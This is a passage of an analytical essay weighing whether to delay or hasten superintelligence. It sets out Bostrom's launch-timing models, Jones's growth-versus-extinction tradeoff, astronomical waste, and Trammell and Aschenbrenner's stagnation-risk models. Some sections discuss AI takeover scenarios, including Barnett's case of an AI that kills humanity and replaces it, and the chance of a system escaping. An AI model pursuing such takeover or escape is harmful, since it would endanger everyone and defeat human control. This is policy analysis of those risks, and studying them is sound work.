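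Risk aversion favors waiting. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this with a figure from health economics, which implies that people would want at least a 60% chance of success before taking that bet.

Even after the waits in the last row, the risk at launch would be 18%, 21% and 48%. A government that used the model to choose its launch date could therefore delay for years and still launch a system with about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

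### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The models so far assume that superintelligence is ready to launch. In a more realistic version, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build it from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to speed up once the system exists, because researchers can test it directly and use it in their work. In his standard schedule, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 16 months, and over the next five years it falls by less than a quarter of what is left.

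The best plan is usually a short pause that captures these early gains. If the technology is five years away, the best pause in the model is about nine months when today's risk is 20%, 1.3 years when it is 50%, and five years when it is 95%.

When the decision-maker can also choose how fast to develop the technology, the best strategy in the model is often to hurry. If superintelligence is ten years away and today's risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei uses similar reasoning when he claims that a pause would have achieved little in 2023 but could achieve a lot with today's models.

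The advice to hurry toward advanced AI and then pause is only good if developers do pause. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A company that paused alone for 16 months would probably fall behind, and its rivals might launch during the pause. He suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period. If such an agreement is unlikely, hurrying brings the danger closer without securing the pause that was supposed to justify hurrying.

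The model also assumes that researchers can safely study a system capable of superintelligence before anyone deploys it, and that the only harm from rushing to build it is the loss of some early safety research. But developers in a hurry might also become careless or choose designs that are harder to control. The assumed burst of safety progress is plausible, but nobody has measured how fast such research would go.

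Bostrom adds that it is better to decide in advance how to respond to safety test results than to fix the length of the pause. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because systems that do well on the tests can launch sooner. The average risk at launch rises from 15% to 17%, but people gain overall because they don't wait for safety work they no longer need.

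### Why this is not an argument about stagnation

Bostrom models the deaths of individuals, so his case for speed, like any argument from yearly losses, doesn't depend on growth stopping. For the same reason, his numbers don't measure how likely stagnation is or how bad it would be.

Stagnation matters in Bostrom's models mainly through medicine. He estimates that if people learned that treatments developed without superintelligence would soon slow aging by 90%, a 50-year wait would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. In the scenario where superintelligence is five years away and carries a 50% risk, cutting the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If medicine stagnates, the risk of dying during the wait stays high. The relevant question is whether ordinary medicine will defeat aging within the lifetime of people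 alive now, which is much narrower than whether growth will continue.

In Bostrom's models, permanent stagnation is also little worse than a very long delay, because the models count only people alive today, almost all of whom will be dead within a hundred years. With a 3% discount rate, the best choice in one case is to wait 612 years, and none of them would live that long.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

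Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) is closer to the stagnation argument, because it treats economic growth as the main benefit of AI. In its basic example, a planner who wants to maximize welfare decides how many years to run an AI that raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. Growth stops when the planner turns the AI off, so the example assumes the accelerationists' first premise, that there is no growth without AI.

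In Jones's model, running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of losing everything. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. The expected loss is then 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the gain, so the model's planner goes ahead. As people get richer, another 10% adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose by dying. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

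How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, often written θ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. Each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare if θ is 1, but half as much as the previous doubling if θ is 2.

| θ | Years of AI | Income at the end (start = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

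Economists use all three of these values, so an ordinary disagreement about θ can change the acceptable risk from one in three to one in fifty. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year would be 12% of a year's consumption, and the planner would never turn the AI on.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. Its planner accepts very little risk of extinction when θ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. When θ is 1 or less, the planner accepts much more risk, and faster growth increases the amount it will accept.

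Jones finds that the planner tolerates far more risk if AI also helps people live longer. For example, if AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year and the planner discounts the future by 1% a year, a person's remaining life is worth 67 discounted years instead of 50. The planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 25% for that gain, even if nobody became any richer.

The difference arises because the benefit of extra income diminishes faster than the benefit of extra years of life. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26 for length of life, far below the values economists use for income. Stagnation would mainly deprive people of rising incomes, and a planner with θ of 2 or more would accept only a small risk of extinction to secure those. A much longer life could justify a large risk, but even a healthy economy might not provide that in time for people alive today.

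### If rejuvenation is uncertain

For his main figures, Bostrom assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence gives everyone centuries of extra life. He calls this conservative, because it might also prevent accidents or let people upload their minds. But aging might be very hard to reverse, even for a well-behaved superintelligence.

The table gives the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching, assuming that rejuvenation might not happen and that people would then live a normal lifespan.

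| Chance that rejuvenation works | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |

Without discounting, the argument holds even if rejuvenation is unlikely, since a 10% chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 140 years in expectation. Someone who discounts at 3% and thinks rejuvenation unlikely should accept only a fairly small risk. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about launching it because one of them discounts the future more or is more skeptical about rejuvenation.

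The 97% figure also assumes that everyone gets the treatments, because it describes everyone's life expectancy. One reader in the LessWrong discussion imagined a world in which only the roughly 3,000 billionaires benefit. If each lived for 1,400 years, the average human life would lengthen by about four hours. That is an extreme case, and most medicines eventually become cheap.

Another reader complained that Bostrom works out what would happen if ordinary medicine defeated aging first, but never estimates how likely that is. Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity would be a good reason to wait longer, but said that progress has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he sees this as another reason to pause late instead of early. He still gave no probability, so readers can't tell how much a reasonable chance of such progress would lengthen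 his recommended waits.

### What people want besides a long life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only how long and how pleasantly existing people live, and ignores most of what they want. He suggests asking an ordinary person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000. He expects the person to be bewildered rather than to answer 95% or even 1%. Nobody has run such a survey, so this is a guess, but it fits the low priority that most societies give to research on aging.

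Bostrom has some evidence that people value extra years more than others assume. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. But these patients were refusing to give up time they already had, which is different from risking everything to get more.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection in the LessWrong discussion, writing that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom had considered the first wish. Grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. That could be true of concern for living relatives, but nobody needs a quick launch to satisfy the wish for humanity to continue, so that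 wish isn't offset in the same way.

People disagree about how strongly most of us want humanity to continue. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that almost any politician would be horrified by a world in which everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones, and often leave the future ones with debts. Another reader pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked plainly, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom's models require most people to be indifferent to whether they have any descendants, but these replies show only that most people care more about the living than about distant descendants.

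Even modest concern for future generations makes the best wait before launch much longer. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. In every case the reader tested, launch came at least four years later than in Bostrom's version.

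Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct. He said in the discussion that its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a better view. Häggström accuses him of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The paper says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. But the abstract says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", and the conclusion presents the surgery analogy as the appropriate one without repeating that the analogy depends on whose interests count. Someone who reads only the abstract and conclusion could easily mistake a conditional result for a recommendation.

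### Old and young, and who decides

An average wait hides large differences between people. If an AI's risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula with American death rates by age implies that an 80-year-old should want to launch it at once, a 50-year-old after about nine years and a 20-year-old after about 25. Older people are more likely to die while they wait and have less to lose if the launch goes wrong.

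Bostrom notes that people who are sick, poor or miserable also have reason to prefer an early launch of superintelligence. Many ethicists give extra weight to the worst off, and he argues that doing so would usually shorten the best wait before launch. The view that about 70 years makes a full life would instead lengthen the wait, because the old have already had their share and the young might be deprived of theirs. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks people find extra years unappealing mainly when old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove.

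*Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short commentary on LessWrong, observes that Western political leaders tend to be old, which gives them a personal reason to rush. Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors should accept even more. Better safety techniques might therefore tempt these actors to launch sooner, and would not always make the world safer.

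The surgery analogy breaks down over consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation and risks only their own life, whereas a launch of superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including those who had refused. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

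Bostrom replied to a similar complaint from Kulveit that one can study the tradeoffs without saying who should decide, just as a patient may want to know the odds before choosing. He also expects that the decision will not be made in a morally ideal way, so it is useful to know which way to try to influence it. These points justify doing the calculation, but they don't give people who like the result a right to impose the risk on others.

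A ban would also override people's wishes. A woman dying of cancer might accept a 20% risk for the chance of a cure, and a government that blocked the cure would be interfering with her choice, not just declining to help her. But a launch would be the greater imposition, because it could kill billions of healthy people who never agreed to the gamble, while a ban would leave her with the disease she already has.

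## What delay costs future generations

People who don't exist yet have no say in whether AI is launched or banned, but they could vastly outnumber people alive today. On the impersonal view, their lives count as much as anyone's. Counting them makes delay look like an enormous loss, but only if the calculation leaves out the risk of extinction.

### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives humanity gives up by settling space later. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. If each of them lived for a century, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. Minds running on computers could be far more numerous, and for those Bostrom estimated the loss at about 10^29 lives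 per second.

The losses in this calculation are lives that never begin, rather than deaths. They matter to a total utilitarian, who wants the sum of well-being across all time to be as large as possible. Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should prioritize making technology safer over speeding it up, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay loses only a small part of it.

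Suppose a mature civilization would last for T years, each equally valuable, and that its chance of coming about is p. A delay of D years that raises this chance by one percentage point breaks even when

(p + 0.01)·(T − D) = p·T

which gives D = 0.01·T/(p + 0.01). If T is a billion years and the chance rises from 80% to 81%, the break-even delay is 12.3 million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years", and since galaxies last for billions of years, it could be several times higher. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

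The number of stars doesn't appear in the formula because doubling the future population doubles the loss from both delay and extinction. The comparison depends on how long the future lasts. If civilization would last only a million years, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 12,000 years of delay, and if it would last a thousand years, about 12. A civilization that still faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year after launching superintelligence would survive for only about a thousand years on average. The 10-million-year figure therefore assumes that the annual risk of extinction eventually falls almost to zero.

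### Permanent stagnation

Bostrom's argument implies that a delay matters little but that permanent stagnation, which fits his definition of an existential risk, matters a lot. If Earth's population stayed at ten billion for another 100,000 years, about 10^13 more people would live. By Bostrom's lower estimate, a settled supercluster would produce that many lives in less than a second.

A longtermist deciding whether to support a pause should therefore care far more about whether it ends than about how long it lasts. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from launching superintelligence to 10%, down from 20%, but might never end. If a world that never builds AI has almost no value by comparison, the pause is worth it only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below 11%. If the pause cuts the risk only to 19%, that chance must be below 1.2%. A world without advanced AI might still settle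 other planets slowly, which would make a permanent ban less harmful than these figures imply.

Stagnation that eventually ends is just a long delay. Ten thousand years of it would use up 0.001% of a billion-year future. On this view, even a dark age longer than recorded history would matter mainly if it made extinction more likely or recovery impossible.

### What earlier progress is worth

The philosopher Toby Ord questions whether bringing all progress forward is good. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines a graph of humanity's quality of life over time and slides the curve one year to the left, so that science, wealth, institutions and moral norms all arrive a year early. If quality of life keeps rising, people in every later year are better off than they would have been.

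Humanity will end some day, and the effect of advancing progress by a year depends on what ends it. If the end comes at a fixed date, because the sun burns out or an asteroid hits, humanity skips a year at today's level of progress and gains one at the final level. If progress itself leads to the end, for instance through the invention of a weapon that anyone can use to destroy civilization, the end also comes a year early, so humanity skips a year at today's level and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

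Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, gives approximate formulas for the gain. Let v0 be the value of a year now, vτ the value of a year at the end, and δt the number of years by which everything moves forward:

- If the end date stays fixed, the gain is (vτ − v0)·δt.
- If the end moves forward too, the gain is −v0·δt, which is a loss as long as life today is worth living.

Neither formula contains the length of the future. To see how much this matters, suppose the value of a year rises in a straight line from 1 today to 100 in a million years. The table compares three changes, using Ord's formulas for the first two.

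| | Gain if the end date is fixed | Gain if the end moves too |
|---|---|---|
| All progress comes one year earlier | 99 | −1 |
| All progress is permanently 1% faster | About 490,000 | About −500,000 |
| Extinction risk today falls by one point | About 500,000 | About 500,000 |

The first row also describes a delay, with the signs reversed. A one-year delay loses 99 units or gains 1, and either is tiny compared with one point of extinction risk. The second row is closer to what people who fear stagnation have in mind. A permanently lower rate of progress does harm in proportion to the length of the future, unless civilization would soon reach a ceiling anyway. Ord adds that a breakthrough speeds up history permanently only if it would otherwise never have happened. If it would have happened later, it just brings progress forward. A five-year wait for AI therefore belongs in the first row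 and a permanent ban in the second.

Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. His result also weakens the case for progress less than it first seems to. If a year at the end is worth 100 times a year now, bringing everything forward by a year is good on average unless the chance that the end also comes a year earlier is above 99%. Bringing everything forward could also help if humanity skipped a year's worth of danger along with the year. Ord also accepts that progress may be better than stasis, in which case people should protect it if it is fragile.

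Slowing AI would not delay all progress, however. Medicine, moral debate and research on AI safety would continue while the most capable models were delayed. Ord calls a change in the relative speed of different fields "differential progress", and he is open to the idea that society should advance institutions and delay some technologies. The case for a pause depends on that difference in speed, because a pause that froze safety research along with everything else would bring almost no benefit to offset its small loss.

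### Barnett's four objections

Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded the job-automation company Mechanize, is the most persistent critic of using Bostrom's argument to justify slowing AI. In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he lists four assumptions behind it and finds none overwhelmingly convincing.

The first assumption is that value is proportional to resources, so that two galaxies are worth twice as much as one. Many people doubt this, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Ord notes that Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so humanity could have a billion-year future to lose even if space were worth nothing. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would still be worth more than 10 million years of delay. A critic who rejects this conclusion has to deny that a longer future is better, or hold that each additional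 life matters less as the total number of lives in history grows.

Barnett also objects to treating people as replaceable. If everyone alive died painlessly and equally happy strangers took over their work, almost everyone except a total utilitarian would see a loss. This is a strong objection to total utilitarianism, but Bostrom's sum is so large that giving the eight billion people alive today any reasonable extra weight hardly changes it. The objection affects the choice only if someone refuses to count present and future people in one sum, for example by reserving a fixed share of moral concern for people who already exist.

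The third assumption is that delay doesn't change what the later civilization values. Barnett points out that people who worry about giving AI the wrong values think human values are fragile, so they should also expect thousands of years of cultural and biological change to alter those values. That is a good reason not to take a 10-million-year delay literally, but a much weaker objection to a ten-year delay, in which values might shift somewhat for better or worse.

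The fourth assumption, that future well-being counts as much as present well-being, affects the results most. Discounting future well-being by 1% a year cuts the break-even delay for one percentage point of risk from 12.3 million years to about 15 months. Even a rate of 0.01% a year reduces the delay to 124 years. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, and Ord cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when others, such as future generations, received benefits.

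### The case that rests on people alive now

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases his case for faster AI development on the billions of people who would get better medicine and higher incomes sooner. He argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, since experts can't agree on what a housing rule will do over the next thirty years. Almost everyone would reject a proposal to start a devastating war on the grounds that it would do more good than harm within a billion years, and he thinks people should reject the same reasoning about AI policy.

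Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Counting lives supports both judgments. In a world of 8.2 billion people, one point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year, so AI arriving a year sooner could prevent at most that many deaths. Cutting the risk by one point would therefore justify about 16 months of delay, or longer if AI could prevent only some of those deaths. At today's death rate, a ten-year delay would lead to at most about 620 million preventable deaths, well below Barnett's figure of nearly a billion.

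Someone who counts only living people and someone who also counts future people could agree on every fact about AI and still differ by a factor of several million on how much delay is worthwhile. The gap may matter less in practice, since both would support a five-year pause that lowered the risk by ten percentage points. They disagree about long delays that add little safety, so the size of the safety gain matters, and Barnett thinks it is very small.

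Barnett's other main argument is that Bostrom's reasoning fits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, but an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilization and might settle the galaxy. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people killed, but he doesn't think it would destroy the long-run future, because intelligent life from Earth would continue.

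This is a serious challenge to longtermists who say they care about all minds equally. They can answer that the AIs might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy the civilization they built. Barnett replies that this assumes, without justification, that only biological brains can produce moral value. But uncertainty is enough to keep the risk important. If there is a 10% chance that the AIs' lives would have no moral value, and a 90% chance that they would be as valuable as human lives, avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk would still outweigh a million years of delay. Toby Tremlett, who commented on the post, added that AI might also help someone make a lethal virus before machines could run power plants without people, in which case nothing would replace humanity.

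### Would the effects last?

David Denkenberger, who studies global catastrophes, replied that the two futures would have to be almost exactly equal in value for replacement not to matter in the long run, which he considered very unlikely. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover now may only postpone the loss of human control, in which case the benefit would be a somewhat longer human era, which is brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that humanity would probably lose control eventually, but said that the stakes remain astronomical even if the chance of keeping control is one in a billion.

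The arithmetic supports Denkenberger at moderate odds but not at that extreme. Suppose AI successors would be worth nothing and the future lasts a billion years. If preventing a takeover has a 1% chance of securing lasting human control, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth more than 100,000 years of delay. If the chance is one in a billion, the same reduction is worth about four or five days. The stakes would still be enormous, but so would the loss from delay, because both involve the same huge future.

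Many longtermists regard extinction as the clearest exception to the rule that the effects of present actions fade. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* calls it a clear "lock-in" event, meaning one that predictably affects the very long-run future. If everyone is dead, no later generation can bring humanity back. But people who avoid extinction this century could still die out in the next, so the lasting benefit of preventing extinction depends on later generations surviving too.

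The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a more radical objection in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He denies that anyone can justifiably say whether human extinction would have good or bad consequences a billion years from now. He adds that even if people could guess, the chance of making a difference would shrink to almost nothing as uncertainties compound. For example, if each century had a 1% chance of erasing the effect of a present decision, the effect would have about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years. His first claim is hard to accept in full, because if humanity's future would probably be good and nothing would take its place, extinction is probably bad, even if we know little about the details.

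But another civilization might take humanity's place. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilization while Earth was still habitable. It also gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if nobody from Earth did. If those civilizations were as good as a human one, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. That would cut Bostrom's 10 million years to 2.5 million, still far longer than any delay governments could plan.

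The same essay accepts part of Barnett's argument about replacement. Someone who thinks it is hopeless to predict which civilizations will be better can't also be confident that an AI takeover would be bad in the long run. They need a reason to expect the AI civilization to be worse than the human one, and the permanence of extinction is not such a reason.

The essay disagrees with Barnett about whether the effects of present choices will fade, because advanced AI could make institutions far more durable. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies in many places and regularly compare the working version with the original. Laws and values have changed throughout history partly because the people who upheld them died, and such an AI would not. If that is possible, a decision made this century about who controls AI could matter for millions of years, and it could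 preserve a dictatorship just as well as human control. A delay would then also affect the far future by changing who is in power when the technology arrives, and it is very hard to predict whether waiting ten years would put it in better hands.

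## Whether a halt in technology is itself dangerous

A world that stopped developing technology might destroy itself before it started again, because nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses already exist. Most comparisons between delay and extinction leave out this risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, built an economic model of it and summed up his conclusion in *The Risks of Stagnation* as "it is stagnation that is risky". He then rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely, so even someone who cares only about survival would usually have reason to favor it.

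### When the danger depends on the level of technology

Let δ be the hazard rate from human activity. The chance that humanity never destroys itself is

exp(−∫δ dt)

where the integral adds up the hazard over all future time. If the total is infinite, the chance of survival is zero. So humanity has a long future only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and falls fast enough.

The simplest version of the model assumes that the hazard, meaning the yearly risk of catastrophe, depends only on how advanced technology is, so total risk depends on how long the world stays at each level. Suppose that technology would reach a safe level in fifty years at today's pace, and that the hazard until then is 0.2% a year. Over fifty years the hazard adds up to 0.1, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. At twice the pace it is 4.9%, and at half the pace 18%. If progress stops for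 good before then, the hazard stays at 0.2% a year forever and catastrophe is eventually certain.

Acceleration lowers total risk in this model even if the next technologies are more dangerous than today's. Yearly risk would rise sooner, but people would also leave the dangerous period sooner.

If no level of technology is ever safe, catastrophe will eventually happen however fast technology advances. Acceleration then can't make catastrophe more likely, but it can make it happen sooner, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. A world that stops at a hazard of 0.1% a year lasts a thousand years on average, while one that advances quickly to a permanent hazard of 1% a year lasts about a hundred. Someone who doubts that technology will ever become safe therefore has a reason to slow down that the survival formula leaves out.

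A catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually may also be a long way off. If the risk during a halt is 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 5% within fifty years and 63% within a thousand. The result is a strong objection to stopping technology forever, but it has little bearing on a pause of five or ten years.

### Why wealth might bring safety

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea of a time of perils, in which a civilization has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why such a period could end. Pollution often rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air, a pattern economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. Existential risk might also rise and then fall as a civilization grows richer.

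In the paper's model, a planner decides each year what share x of potential consumption people actually consume. The planner gives up the rest for safety, by spending on things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous production methods. In the paper's worked example, the hazard is proportional to A·x², where A is the level of technology. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, x stays the same and the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption at its earlier level, x halves and so does the hazard.

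While people are poor, extra consumption is worth so much to them that the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard falls fast enough for survival only if θ, the curvature of utility from Jones's model, is above 1; otherwise, catastrophe is certain even under the planner's best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set θ at 1.5, in line with common estimates.

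The example starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and assumes that technology grows by 2% a year. It sets today's hazard at 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. The hazard peaks a little below 0.2% a year around 2049 and then declines. The chance of surviving from today onward is about 65%.

Now suppose that technology jumps ten years ahead overnight. The world skips the risk it would have run in those years, which is

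0.001·∫e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011

with t running from 0 to 10. Survival becomes e^0.011, or 1.011, times as likely, so its probability rises by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the time of perils in this example is very long. In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year and takes about 170 years to halve, so more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. The jump removes about a fortieth of the total.

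As a rough estimate from the same numbers, a ten-year halt in all technological progress would add 0.01 to the total and reduce the chance of survival from 65% to about 64.4%. If the world also faced a superintelligence launch with a 20% risk of catastrophe, lowering that risk to 19.2% would be enough to offset the risk added by the halt.

Permanent stagnation is far worse, since it reduces the chance of survival from 65% to zero. Technological progress that is too slow has the same effect. In the worked example, if technology grows as a power of time, the exponent must be above 5 for humanity to have any chance of lasting survival. When the number of researchers stays constant, as in one of the earlier growth examples, technology eventually grows only as the cube root of time. On these assumptions, the gradual slowdown that growth economists describe would eventually be as fatal as a complete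 stop, although it might take thousands of years.

This is the best reason to think stagnation is dangerous, not just disappointing. It depends heavily on the planner, because the hazard falls only if somebody uses wealth to improve safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in the model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They note that Andreessen's manifesto could be read as saying that society should never give up much consumption for safety, and that nothing in their paper supports this view.

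### When the danger comes from new steps

A virus laboratory or a powerful AI may be most dangerous when people first try it. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. To model it, they make the hazard proportional to

(dA/dt)^ζ

where dA/dt is the speed of technological progress and ζ measures how strongly danger responds to speed. If progress is twice as fast, the yearly hazard is 2^ζ times as high, but the world spends half as long on each stretch of technology. Total risk is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). The table applies this to a stretch of technology that carries a 20% risk at the original speed, assuming that nobody adjusts safety policy.

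| ζ | Risk at half speed | Risk at the original speed | Risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 20% | 27% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% | 36% |

If ζ is 1, progress resembles Russian roulette, in that each new technology carries a risk that does not depend on how soon it follows the last. Jones's model of the AI dilemma makes this assumption. Nobody has measured ζ, but a value above 1 is plausible for AI if researchers need time to learn from each model before they train the next. A value below 1 would fit if one round of precautions protects against many new systems at once.

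If all risk is of this kind and ζ is above zero, a complete halt is the safest path, because the world never takes the later steps. Stagnation would still prevent humanity from achieving most of what it could, but it wouldn't threaten survival.

Faster progress can be safer than the table suggests, because a sensible planner spends more on safety when that progress raises the hazard. In the worked example, a brief acceleration then lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 5, rather than below 1. But the higher threshold applies only once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, which happens in about 2049 in the example. It also depends on one safety measure covering many experiments, as testing wastewater for new viruses does. Some measures, such as protective equipment, have to be bought for every laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the model is not a thorough study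 of transition risk.

The real world contains both kinds of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write in the abstract of a revised version that the risk-minimizing growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, they add that this rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. It remains above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

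A simple example shows what "positive" can mean. Let v be the speed of progress relative to today's. The risk from existing technology over a given stretch of progress is s/v, because a faster world gets through the stretch sooner. With ζ at 2, the risk from new steps is c·v. The sum is lowest when

v = √(s/c)

If new steps are as dangerous as existing technology at today's speed, today's speed is the safest. If they are four times as dangerous, half of today's speed is safest, and if they are a hundred times as dangerous, a tenth of it is. 2PM concludes that people reduce risk by advancing past it, but the safest speed, though above zero, can be much slower than today's.

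### State and transition risk within AI

AI development has both kinds of risk too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of using a given model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one. The second danger depends on how much capability increases, not how quickly, which is the case of ζ = 1. Slowing down therefore adds months of exposure to existing models without reducing the danger of training stronger ones. A pause avoids the danger of training stronger models while it lasts, but exposure to existing models continues.

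Neither measure makes the world safer if it later takes the same steps with the same knowledge, so the benefit has to come from safety research done in the extra time. This is a serious objection to pausing when existing AI is already dangerous. It also complicates Bostrom's advice to pause late, since the most capable systems may be the riskiest to have around. A developer could reduce that risk by studying a system without releasing it, provided nobody steals it and it doesn't escape.

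### How long to wait when waiting is dangerous

Binder's 2021 model of AI deployment, which gave the few-percent risk that humanity might rationally accept, contains a rule for choosing the launch date. Let R be the risk of catastrophe from launching superintelligence, which falls as safety research continues. Let δ be the background hazard, which a successful launch would end. If the launch comes after t years, the chance of survival is

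e^(−δt)·(1 − R)

Waiting helps as long as 1 − R, the chance of a safe launch, grows by a larger percentage each year than δ. When R is small, this means that people should wait until another year of research would lower the AI risk by no more percentage points than the background hazard adds. If R falls at a continuous rate r, they should launch when

R = δ/(δ + r)

This is the formula Bostrom derives for individuals, with a person's annual chance of dying replaced by humanity's annual chance of dying out. The table is based on an assumed AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, so r is 0.105.

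| Background hazard | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.9% | 29 years | 96% |
| 1% a year | 8.7% | 8 years | 84% |

Launching at once would give an 80% chance of survival. It would be the best choice only if the background hazard were above about 2.6% a year, a rate at which humanity would be unlikely to last another forty years. With Bostrom's individual death rate of 2.5%, the wait was only eight months. People who count only those alive today and people who care about humanity's survival can therefore use the same formula and recommend very different delays.

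The rule also implies that people should eventually launch even a very dangerous superintelligence if research can't make it safer and the background hazard never falls, because the alternative is certain extinction. This relies on the strong assumptions that a successful launch would end every other danger and that nothing else could. If superintelligence would leave some of the danger in place, waiting longer makes sense.

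Decision-makers may also assume different levels of background danger. A government that expects a nuclear attack might put the danger to itself at 1% a year when the danger to humanity is 0.1%. Under the rule, it would launch AI at about nine times the risk that is best for everyone.

Other new technologies remain a danger while AI is delayed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that AI is probably the largest single transition risk, so an extra year of delay might reduce total risk even if other technologies can't be delayed. But safety research has diminishing returns. At some point, another year of it would reduce risk by less than a year of waiting adds, for example through the chance that someone invents self-replicating nanotechnology. The essay therefore rejects a delay of hundreds or thousands of years.

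### Would a world without new technology be safe?

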